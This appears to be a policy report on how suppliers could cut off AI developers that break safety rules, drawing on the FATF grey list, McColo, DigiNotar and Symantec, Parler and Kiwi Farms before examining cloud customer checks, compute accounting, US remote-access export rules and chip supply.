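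Listed countries usually do what is required to be removed. The FATF listed Pakistan in June 2018 and removed it in October 2022, after it had completed 34 agreed actions. During that time, Pakistani courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. Critics suspect that some governments pass laws to satisfy the assessors and then don't enforce them. The studies of capital flows can't settle whether this happens, because they measure the economic penalty of being listed rather than the reforms that follow.

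A grey list for AI developers would need two things that don't yet exist: a body that inspects every developer against the same criteria, as the FATF and its regional partners do with countries, and a reason for suppliers to act on the list. Banks have their own motive to avoid listed countries because regulators fine them heavily for handling laundered money. Cloud companies face no comparable penalty for renting machines to developers with poor safety practices, so they might ignore the list.

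### McColo and the fall in spam

On November 11, 2008, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric disconnected McColo, a small Californian hosting firm, from the internet. McColo's customers included the controllers of several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent much of the world's spam. Complaints had achieved little, but both companies withdrew their service after *Washington Post* reporters shared the results of their investigation with them (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*). Six major botnets lost contact with the machines they controlled.

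Spam fell immediately after the disconnection. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* put the drop at about 60%, and Google (2009) put it at 70%. Other estimates ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because some people counted spam only after their filters had removed most of it. At a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers, Clayton found that the effect varied with the type of spam. For a few of those customers, the provider rejected mail to nonexistent addresses. It had rejected as many as 900,000 such messages on some days, and the number fell to about 50,000 after the disconnection.

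McColo was back online within four days. It found a reseller that connected it to Telia, a Nordic carrier, and the botnets began sending spam again. Telia cut the connection within hours. The botnets' owners then moved many of their control servers to Russia. Google reported in January 2009 that spam had grown by 156% since November. If spam had started from 30% of its old level, that growth would bring it back to about 77%. Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reported that spam had fully recovered by the second half of March. It suggested that spammers were building sturdier botnets and running them below capacity to avoid exposing another host.

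The effects of later disconnections wore off even faster. Spam rebounded in less than a month after the host 3FN went down in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did, according to Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010). The spammers had learned not to depend on one host. McColo had even benefited from an earlier exclusion. Investigators told Spamhaus that many of McColo's control servers had come from Intercage, a host that went offline in autumn 2008.

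The case suggests that a rogue developer could resume small jobs elsewhere after being cut off. A botnet's control server needs little computing power, so its owner can set it up again almost anywhere, and a developer that needs only a few machines to run a finished model could do the same. A developer in the middle of a training run on 32,000 chips could not reconnect through an unsuspecting reseller over a weekend, and its move would be easier to see.

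### Browsers and certificate authorities

When a browser opens a secure website, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. The makers of browsers and operating systems keep lists of the authorities they trust. If they remove an authority, its certificates produce warnings or errors and become nearly worthless to its customers. *Tracing Your Roots* (Ma, Austgen and colleagues, 2021) examined the software behind most web traffic and found that nearly all of it took its list from Apple, Microsoft or Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

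Mozilla, Google and Microsoft stopped trusting DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, in 2011 after a hacker used its systems to issue fraudulent certificates, including one for Google's sites. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons for making the removal permanent: DigiNotar had found some of the fraud six weeks earlier without telling Mozilla, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. A court declared the company bankrupt on September 20, about three weeks after Mozilla's announcement (Virus Bulletin, *Diginotar declared bankrupt*, 2011).

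The removal had gaps. The Dutch government, which used DigiNotar for its own websites, at first persuaded Mozilla to exempt those certificates, but dropped the request after an audit. Another authority, Entrust, had also vouched for DigiNotar in 2007, and its endorsement ran until August 2013. *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing* (2020) explains that software that had removed DigiNotar without also blocking this endorsement could go on accepting its certificates for up to two years. Mozilla closed this gap within days by marking DigiNotar as explicitly distrusted.

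Symantec was a much larger authority, and browser makers had to treat it differently. After a public posting in January 2017 drew attention to improper certificates, an investigation found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight and had known for some time about their security problems. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set a schedule for Chrome to reject the older certificates from April 2018 and nearly all the rest from October. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a minority stake. It fared far better than DigiNotar, but no longer issued website certificates.

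Even with that much notice, many websites were slow to replace their certificates. In July 2018, 3.5% of the million most popular sites still used certificates due for rejection, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*. That autumn the figure was still well over 1%, although DigiCert was offering free replacements, and Mozilla (2018) postponed the final step in Firefox to avoid disrupting its users. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of the Linux operating system, could not copy Mozilla's partial distrust because their lists allowed only full trust or none. Ma and colleagues found that both ended up trusting some Symantec certificates again.

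Private companies enforced a rule more completely in this case than in any of the others, but certificate authorities are unusually easy to exclude. They sell the browser makers' acceptance, which no other supplier can provide. An AI app that depends on Apple's store is in a similar position, but a trained model runs just as well on a computer whose maker disapproves of it. Evidence was also easier to obtain than it would be for a skipped safety test, because anyone who comes across a bad certificate can inspect it.

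The browser makers also rewarded honesty. Earlier in 2011, another authority, Comodo, had also issued false certificates but reported them immediately. Mozilla blocked those certificates but kept Comodo on the list. Some readers of Mozilla's announcement thought this too lenient. Others replied that removing Comodo would only teach authorities to hide their mistakes, which is the problem Ali and Miller identified with permanent bans.

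### Parler

Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with the American far right, on January 11, 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. Apple and Google removed its app from their stores. The companies accused Parler of failing to deal with violent threats. Parler had about 2.3 million daily users and went offline almost overnight.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, measured where those users went. Their data came from the Nielsen Company, which pays people to let it track their browsing. They compared 344 people who had used Parler in December 2020 with 652 similar people who had used other fringe networks, such as Gab and Rumble, but not Parler. If both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change among the Parler users is the effect of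 the shutdown. This method, called difference-in-differences, matters here because interest in all fringe networks was surging after the attack.

| Change in the chance of using a site on a given day | Desktop | Mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Parler | −7.4 points | −17.6 points |
| Other fringe networks | +10.9 points | +15.9 points |

Across all fringe networks combined, including Parler, the change was small and not statistically significant. The shutdown therefore hurt Parler without reducing its users' interest in that kind of site. The evidence covers only a few weeks of unusual political tension, and excluding several networks at once could have a different effect.

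Parler came back on February 15. The large hosting companies had refused it, but SkySilk, a small provider near Los Angeles, agreed to host it, and a Russian firm and a Seattle firm supplied other services, as The New York Times (2021) reported. The app stores had more success than Amazon in changing what Parler did. Apple approved a revised version in April, after a three-month absence (Morris (2021) describes the letter in *Far-right social media app Parler is coming back to the App Store*). Parler excluded some content from its iPhone app but kept it on its website and in its Android version, according to The Verge's *Parler returns to Apple App Store with some content excluded*.

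A maker of AI companions could expect much the same treatment. It would probably find another host within weeks, and it would change its iPhone app if Apple insisted. Its users might meanwhile move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, and the exclusion would then punish the company without making those users any safer.

### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members harass people, many of them transgender or disabled, and some of the targets have killed themselves. It lost its card payments and advertising in 2016, and hundreds of hosting providers turned it away between 2014 and 2019, with no visible effect on its activity. In August 2022 a member falsely reported a Canadian activist to the police as a murderer, which brought armed officers to her home. She started a campaign on Twitter to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks, which knock a site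 offline by flooding it with traffic.

Cloudflare at first refused, arguing that it should act on court orders and not on popular opinion. On September 3, twelve days into the campaign, it withdrew its protection, citing an immediate threat to human life. A Russian competitor, DDoS-Guard, dropped the forum two days later, and another replacement, DiamWall, did the same on September 15. In October, several of the roughly 15 largest carriers of internet traffic began refusing to route data to the forum. The forum was completely offline for about a week in September and another in October.

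Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) had been copying the forum's public posts for years. Their data covered 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 active users, along with 525,000 Telegram messages, estimates of visits to six web addresses and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. Their paper, *No Easy Way Out*, compares daily activity before and after Cloudflare's withdrawal, over the period from July to December 2022. A randomly chosen day before the withdrawal had more posts than a randomly chosen day after it about 94% of the time.

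That figure is partly due to the two inactive weeks, which count as days with no posts. But after the forum had recovered, its posts, users and traffic were still down by about half. Most of the users who left had never posted much. Before the disruption, 9% of users wrote 80% of the posts. About half of this core group stayed, compared with 13% of everyone else. Publicity also brought in nearly 1,500 newcomers, whose posts were at first two to two and a half times as toxic as usual. A rival forum, Lolcow Farm, showed no significant change in activity, so a wider trend is less likely to have caused the fall. The study could not measure harassment away from the forum, so it doesn't show whether the victims were safer.

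The operator fought back skilfully. He switched providers repeatedly, directed users to spare web addresses and Telegram, wrote his own software to defend against attacks and moved the forum to a hosting company he had founded. His opponents lost interest long before he did. Their tweets peaked at nearly 900 a day on August 25, fell below 100 a day within a few weeks and then almost stopped. The activist wrote, "Kiwi Farms is dead, and I am moving on to the next campaign", while the operator was still working to restore the forum.

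One supplier had more power over the forum than any other, and for that reason felt least entitled to use it alone. Harica, a Greek company, is one of only two that issue certificates for sites on the dark web, a part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software. In May 2023 it announced that it would revoke the forum's certificates. Its staff received threats, but also a polite message about how few alternatives the forum had, and the next day Harica postponed the decision until the police had investigated.

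Like the forum's operator, an anonymous group that publishes open-weight models may care more about its project than about money. Exclusion might still drive away casual users, who don't want to hunt for a new web address. Losing 87% of them would help a great deal if the harm came from millions of people chatting with a careless product, but very little if it came from a handful trying to build a weapon.

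### Threats that leave nothing to count

All of these cases share a bias, because a threat that works produces no exclusion to study. The condition in the previous section implies that a developer will break a rule despite the threat only if it has a lot to gain or little to lose, so the cases on record disproportionately involve developers that were unlikely to give in. Suppose suppliers threaten 100 developers, 70 comply, and the suppliers cut off the other 30, of whom nine then give in. Anyone who studies only the exclusions will find a success rate of 30%, although 79 of the 100 developers ended up obeying.

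Political scientists have tried to correct for this. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that targets of American pressure made larger concessions when the dispute ended at the threat stage than when the United States carried out its threat. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, compiled by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, covers both threats and sanctions, with 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* points out that companies may likewise adjust before a country is grey-listed, while the FATF is still evaluating it. If money leaves early, the drop on the day of listing understates the full effect.

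The example does not show that exclusion works far better than it seems to. If the 70 compliant developers would have obeyed without the threat, the true rate is still nine out of 30. Senders may also prefer to threaten targets they expect to give in. The internet cases are biased toward successes. People studied McColo because spam fell so far, while dozens of other hosts may have lost their connections with no effect that anyone noticed.

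### What separated lasting effects from brief ones

Spam took about four months to recover after McColo was disconnected, and Parler was offline for five weeks. DigiNotar never came back, and Symantec never returned to issuing website certificates. The speed of the cutoff doesn't explain why some exclusions lasted and others didn't, since McColo lost its connection overnight while Symantec had more than a year's notice.

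The effects of exclusion lasted when the target could neither buy nor make an adequate substitute, and one willing seller was enough to end them. The number of suppliers that refused doesn't explain which effects lasted. Kiwi Farms lost more suppliers than any other target here, but it survived because a few still served it and its operator could build the rest. DigiNotar couldn't build a substitute because it depended on the browsers other people used.

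Lasting exclusions also continued without public attention. Once a browser update had removed a certificate authority, every copy of the browser kept rejecting its certificates, and customs officers enforced the ozone treaty as part of their ordinary work. By contrast, suppliers refused McColo after a newspaper investigation and Kiwi Farms after a Twitter campaign. New suppliers had no standing instruction to refuse them, so someone had to persuade each one separately.

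Offering targets a way to end their exclusion also helped when the aim was to change their behaviour rather than remove them. Pakistan completed its 34 actions and Parler changed its iPhone app because each knew what would end the exclusion and could accept those terms. The operator of Kiwi Farms could have satisfied his critics only by closing the forum, so he had good reason to resist.

Finally, an exclusion could destroy its target and still fail in its purpose. McColo lost its business, but its customers went elsewhere and the spam returned. DigiNotar's customers also went elsewhere, but that solved the problem because they moved to authorities that browsers still trusted. The certificate cases met all of these conditions, so they can't show which one mattered most.

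## Cutting off cloud computing

A developer that rents compute runs its programs on a cloud provider's machines, and the provider can shut them down within minutes. Deciding whom to cut off is harder, because the provider has to learn who a customer is and what they are doing, usually without reading their code.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) describes four roles for compute providers: securing their customers' models against theft, keeping records of who used which machines, verifying what customers tell them, and enforcing rules by restricting access. The paper is mostly about providers helping a regulator, but adds that a provider could write safety conditions into its terms of service and enforce them itself. That may be the only option against a rogue developer.

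The security role matters to enforcement too, since a cut-off achieves little once someone has copied the model to another machine. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that ordinary cloud security, used properly, would stop most opportunistic thieves but not state-backed hackers.

### Identity and ownership

The first step is a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it before serving it, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require such checks for anyone who wants a very large amount of compute. Officials would set the threshold with the industry's help and revise it as training methods improve. Providers would keep records, report customers who match a "high-risk" profile and refuse service when the government told them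 to. Microsoft had already called for something similar.

Providers already hold information such as customers' names, bank details, tax numbers and login locations, but customers can fake much of it. For the largest customers, Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from banks called enhanced due diligence, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on a company and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it). Providers could afford this for the few customers who want tens of thousands of chips, but not for everyone who rents a single chip for an afternoon.

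*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates enhanced customer checks as an established method of medium effectiveness. The checks can expose hidden ownership before a sale, but they don't monitor customers afterwards. This weakness matters more for safety than for export control, because a company's nationality rarely changes after it opens an account, whereas a developer might pass every check and later skip a required safety test.

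### What the customer is running

Next the provider has to work out what kind of job, or workload, the customer is running, because a safety rule may cover only one activity, such as training a large model, refining a finished one or serving it to the public. Heim and colleagues found from providers' privacy policies and interviews that customers can tamper with some of the information available for this more easily than with the rest.

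| What the provider may hold | Examples | Can the customer hide or fake it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment card, internet address | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| Measurements of the whole cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Measurements of each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Partly, but the job would probably run more slowly |
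| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | The provider normally cannot see these at all |

A very large training run is easy to spot even without the last row. It keeps thousands of accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI, almost constantly busy. The machines exchange data with each other in regular patterns and communicate little with the internet. A chatbot with millions of users looks different because it receives requests all day, and its computing use rises and falls with them.

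Software can learn to tell such patterns apart. Researchers at MIT released measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on AI accelerators, and classifiers trained on them identified with 95% accuracy which of ten types of model was running. Heim and colleagues doubt that this result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers ran most of the jobs themselves, with more standard software than real customers use and on only a few hardware set-ups. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if each error leads to a report to a regulator.

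Suppose a cloud provider handles 10,000 jobs in a month, of which 20 are very large training runs, and its classifier misjudges 5% of the training runs and 5% of the other jobs. It will correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 499 other jobs. Using billing records to narrow the search avoids most of these false alarms. If only 40 jobs use enough chips to train a very large model, and all 20 training runs are among them, running the classifier on those 40 gives 19 correct flags and one false alarm. The provider can then ask those few customers what they are doing, compare their answers with its measurements, and investigate any discrepancies.

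Billing records and power readings cannot show whether a developer ran a particular safety test or trained on forbidden data. A technique called confidential computing might eventually help. Some chips can run a program in a sealed area and certify what it did, so a customer could prove that it had run a test without revealing the model. In 2024 nobody had fully validated this in commercial use. Until it works, a cloud company has to rely on what the developer tells it.

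### Counting the compute

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer has used. The simplest version needs only the billing records:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds × number of accelerators

Running 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation (the share of its theoretical peak that a chip achieves in practice) would produce about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about three times the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk, and about a third of the threshold in California's SB 53.

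Utilisation is the only number in the formula that the provider has to guess, and the guess rarely matters much. The total would be 2.3 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10^25 at 50%, and neither threshold lies between those totals. If a customer is close to a threshold, the provider can measure utilisation instead, for example from counters built into the chips or from the power they draw.

The result is an upper limit on the size of any one model, because the customer could have used the same 10,000 accelerators to train ten small models, which would need no safety report under most rules. The provider therefore needs the classification as well as the total, or at least a declaration from the customer to check against the measurements.

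### Why providers would have to share records

If the developer divides the work equally among four providers, each one sees about 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Each correctly concludes that the work it hosts is below a threshold of 10^25, so all four miss a run that is about three times the threshold. Banks call the same tactic "structuring" when someone splits a payment to keep each part below the reporting limit.

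Heim and colleagues recommend that providers watch the rate of use as well as the total. A developer needs about 3,200 of these accelerators to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If it rents all 10,000 from one provider for three weeks and then moves to the next, each provider can see a rate far above that, even though the total at each stays under the limit. But if it rents 2,500 from each provider at the same time, the rate at each is too low to attract attention.

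The second arrangement is harder for the developer. Chips that train one model have to exchange data constantly, which is much slower between companies than inside one building. Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centres, but over its own network. Providers also meter data entering and leaving their clusters, so heavy traffic to a competitor's site would be a sign of this arrangement. Better methods for training over slow connections would make it easier.

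To catch a divided run, providers would have to share who ultimately owns each large customer and how much compute it used, how fast and when. They already exchange information with other companies to prevent fraud and assess credit. Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance on how much information competitors may share under antitrust law. Sharing also depends on the identity check. If the four accounts belong to four shell companies and nobody has traced their common owner, the providers will have no reason to add up their compute use.

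### Throttling, suspension and refusal

A provider that finds a breach can respond without closing the account, much as banks do with suspicious payments. It might refuse to supply compute above the threshold until the developer proves that it has met the rule. If the run has already started, the provider can stop only that job, reduce the number of machines or limit what the customer may run while it investigates.

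Throttling can be severe. If the provider takes away three-quarters of the accelerators halfway through a 90-day training run, the remaining 45 days of work will take 180. Throttling is also easy to reverse. Developers regularly save the state of a run in case hardware fails, so even a paused run can restart from the last saved copy. The main loss is the idle time. At $2 per accelerator-hour, pausing 10,000 accelerators for a day costs $480,000, which is a serious sum but small compared with the cost of abandoning the run. A provider that is only fairly sure of a breach can therefore justify pausing a run.

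Pausing a product already in use is riskier than pausing a training run. Users notice at once, and some will leave for good. The developer can also move a finished model more easily than a training run. When Parler was temporarily offline, its users went to other sites, so providers can't assume that a suspension will be harmless or final.

According to Heim and colleagues, cloud providers can easily act against a customer's account, and already commonly do, but they cannot act against a single model without seeing the customer's code or data. A provider that objects to one of a developer's ten products might therefore have to suspend all ten or trust the developer to withdraw the right one.

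### Cut-offs by Microsoft and Google

No large cloud company is known to have cut off a developer for training a dangerous model. Microsoft withdrew services from two other kinds of customer in 2025, and both cases are relevant to how such a cutoff might unfold.

In August of that year, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals-intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, ordered a review and announced on September 25 that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content.

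So a provider can determine that a powerful customer has broken its terms without reading the customer's data. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look, and it took seven weeks to do so. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft stopped taking part in surveillance that its terms prohibited. That was a reasonable aim, but the surveillance could continue elsewhere.

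The other customer was Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft holds 49%. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara in July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its email, Teams accounts and access to stored data. Nayara complained that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. It switched its staff to an Indian email service and sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored its services before the end of the month. The suspension shows how quickly a foreign supplier can damage a customer's operations. The reversal suggests that a provider may restore service when the customer's home courts are ready to hear the case, as they might be for a developer whose government approves of it.

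Google Cloud's suspension of Railway in 2026 was a mistake. Railway hosts applications for other developers, who depend on an account they don't control. If a provider wrongly suspends such a company, it also harms people who have broken no rule. Automatic enforcement would make such errors more likely. A provider could reduce the damage by giving notice, having a person review any suspension of a large account, and keeping the customer's data intact during an appeal. If a training run poses no immediate danger, waiting a day for that review would do little harm.

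### American rules on rented compute

American export controls were written for goods that cross a border. In January 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity over a network falls outside these controls, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that nobody could sell to it without a licence.

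The gap became more awkward as the chip rules tightened. In November 2023 BIS began to require licences for chip sales to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It confirmed on May 31, 2026, that the requirement still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A seller needed a licence to supply chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, but a data centre next door could rent the subsidiary the same chips without one.

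President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, was meant to identify who was training large models. It required companies to report any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with fast enough connections between its machines. A cluster could fall well below this threshold and still train a large model. About 32,000 of the accelerators in the earlier example have a combined peak of less than a third of the threshold, but they could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days. The order also directed the Commerce Department to require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

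In January 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to carry this out. American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer and its beneficial owners. American developers had to report their own large training runs, but no provider confirmed their reports. The government still had little power to cut anyone off. Heim and colleagues point out that it could make a provider restrict an account, or a whole country, only in response to malicious hacking by foreign customers. It had no explicit authority to make a provider stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model, and its powers didn't cover American customers.

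President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The customer-identification proposal was also based on an older order about foreign hackers, which remained in effect, but Commerce appears never to have finalized the proposal.

Congress then considered whether renting counts as exporting. The Remote Access Security Act passed the House on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22. It would let BIS regulate foreigners' access to controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* lists two Republicans and two Democrats behind the Senate version. Still, the bill had passed only the House by mid-November, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported. It will lapse unless the Senate acts before the current Congress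 ends on January 3, 2027.

The Senate version of the bill covers only the rental of basic infrastructure, on which customers install their own software, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A developer could therefore avoid the law by training its model on a managed platform, where the provider also supplies the software. The House version seems broad enough to include finished software, and so perhaps access to AI models. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the Senate version, but warns that a very broad text could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software.

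A smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared on June 26, 2026. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so. That would help providers that want to report a customer but fear legal trouble, though it would do nothing about those that keep quiet because the customer is profitable.

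### The November 2026 rule

BIS's November rule on remote access, issued without waiting for the Senate, leaves the 2009 opinion partly in place, because it requires a licence for sending chips to data centres with large Chinese customers but not for the renting itself. The rule also covers chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster explains that if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the limit, the change of use requires a licence, even if the operator had no part in the original export.

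The limit of 12,000,000 units of processing performance tightly restricts training. In 16-bit arithmetic, it equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, machines at that limit would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. They would need more than a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach California's 10^26.

Operators must also classify workloads, because the rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the exemption on the grounds that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A data centre serving a Chinese social network will need a way to tell whether its chips are ranking videos or training a large language model. Both tasks use accelerators,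 so the exemption will test whether workload classification works outside the laboratory.

BIS expects data centres to investigate their customers' ownership thoroughly, and threatens import restrictions and tighter chip licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. But the rule applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States. This is one reason the Remote Access Security Act could still matter. A cloud company that wants to refuse an American developer on safety grounds must still rely on its own contract.

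### Renting through other companies and countries

Renting has become a major source of compute for Chinese developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls it "a path of least resistance" around the chip controls. IAPS cites reports that China may have remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second. That would increase the country's supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%. Running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, these chips would perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for 20 training runs at California's threshold.

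The estimate relies on press reports, and many of the chips presumably serve users rather than train models. It is also weak evidence of how often customers disguise themselves, because before November 2026 no rule prohibited a Chinese company from renting most of this compute openly. The figure does suggest that foreign clouds have a great deal of compute to withhold, and that some of their customers will have a strong motive to conceal who they are now that a rule prohibits this.

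Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, shows how hard it can be to supervise a provider in another country. It rents Chinese companies computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia, and American officials are investigating whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China. According to a government statement quoted by ABC News, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, which stopped new sales but didn't disable the chips Megaspeed already had. The new licensing rule came 17 months later.

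Subsidiaries and resellers make it harder to identify the final customer. A provider may know that it has rented 5,000 accelerators to a company in Singapore without knowing who has rented them from that company. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, under BIS guidance on American export law, warning signs in a transaction create a duty to inquire, and a company cannot escape liability by avoiding the information. They also discuss audits of how much capacity a cloud company has supplied to each customer, which they consider new, moderately effective and fairly intrusive. Such audits could uncover a very large tenant behind a small company. They would be much less likely to find one that spread its work over dozens of providers, although spreading work that thinly takes a developer more time and money.

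### Privacy and migration

Some customers object that these checks would make cloud companies inform on their customers. The 2024 identification proposal drew this criticism because it covered every foreign customer, however small, and critics also doubted it would stop hackers. Heim and colleagues reply that a scheme for advanced AI could exempt nearly everyone. It would cover a few companies with very large cloud bills, mostly use data that providers already collect, and involve little of the personal information that European privacy law protects.

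This answers the worry about individuals better than the worry about competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, and the size and timing of a customer's training run would interest their researchers. Each provider already knows this about its own customers, but with shared records it would also learn it about the other providers' customers. An independent body could collect the totals and tell a provider only whether a customer had crossed the threshold. The providers would have to trust that body, and somebody would have to pay for it.

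The other common objection is that strict providers will lose business to lax ones. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban on Chinese access to American clouds for this reason, as they expected it to reduce American companies' sales and push China towards its own suppliers. They prefer limits on the largest users and agreements between governments on common standards. They also argue that suppliers keep more control over chips they rent out than chips they sell, because a provider can see how much a customer is using and end its access at any time, whereas an exported chip can't be recalled. On this view, a country worried about a developer should prefer that it rent chips rather than own them.

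American policy has moved in nearly the opposite direction. The government restricts renting abroad, but since January 2026 it has allowed some sales of H200 chips to China. A condition published in the Federal Register requires the buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. This leaves the buyer to police its own customers in a country where American inspectors have little access.

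The migration objection is harder to answer when a provider acts without government backing, because the provider cannot bind its competitors or set standards abroad. Scarcity still helps it against large training runs, though not small jobs. A developer that loses 10,000 linked accelerators may wait months for another provider to have that many free, and the delay might be enough to make the developer run a missing safety test.

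## Cutting off chips to developers that own data centres

Google trains its Gemini models in its own data centres, so no cloud company can stop it by closing an account. When a developer owns its hardware, no outside firm can throttle its training runs or read its billing records. Suppliers can affect such a developer only through what it still has to buy.

For this reason, a cloud ban would not affect about half of the computing power at the leading American laboratories. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much computing power five of them were using at the end of 2025. The estimates are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

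| Laboratory | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Parent company's data centres |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Parent company's data centres |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Parent company's data centres |

Google, Meta and SpaceX account for 3.2 million of the 6.1 million, or 52%. The figure is rough because DeepMind's share alone could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The division between owners and renters has also become less clear in 2026, because SpaceX now rents some of its machines to Anthropic and Google. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A ban on selling chips to Google would eventually hurt Anthropic too, because Anthropic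 rents from Google.

### What suppliers can still withhold

| What suppliers withhold | Status in late 2026 | Effect on chips already installed |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | In use against China since 2022 | None |
| High-bandwidth memory | In use against China since 2024 | None |
| Chip-making machines | In use against China since 2019 | None |
| Spare parts and repairs | Possible, but no known use against an AI developer | The fleet shrinks faster |
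| Software updates | Possible, but no known use against an AI developer | Existing versions keep working |
| Renewable operating licences | Proposal only | Chips stop when the licence runs out |

The best supplier to cut off a developer depends on whose chips the developer uses. Nvidia could seriously harm SpaceX and Meta by refusing to supply them, because both buy large numbers of its chips. It has less power over DeepMind, which trains on processors that Google designs with the American firm Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of these in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s. That is more than DeepMind's estimated total supply nine months earlier, although Google also rents these processors to other companies.

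TSMC manufactures chips for both Nvidia and Google. It also dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, and according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), there is currently no alternative of comparable scale or yield. TSMC could stop making Google's processors without affecting anyone else's. Excluding SpaceX would be harder, because SpaceX buys its chips from Nvidia and TSMC doesn't choose Nvidia's customers.

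Withholding chip-making machines is even blunter, because it holds back a country's whole chip industry and affects AI developers there only years later. A bill before the US Senate would press allied governments to match American controls on these machines, and would apply American rules to their companies if they declined. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML, a Dutch company that makes such machines (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)).

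Suppliers could also refuse to service what they have already sold. Since October 2022, American rules have barred US citizens from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Withdrawing support from a data centre would do less damage, because its owner can strip broken servers for parts and keep using the software it has. The owner would mainly lose security fixes and support for new training methods.

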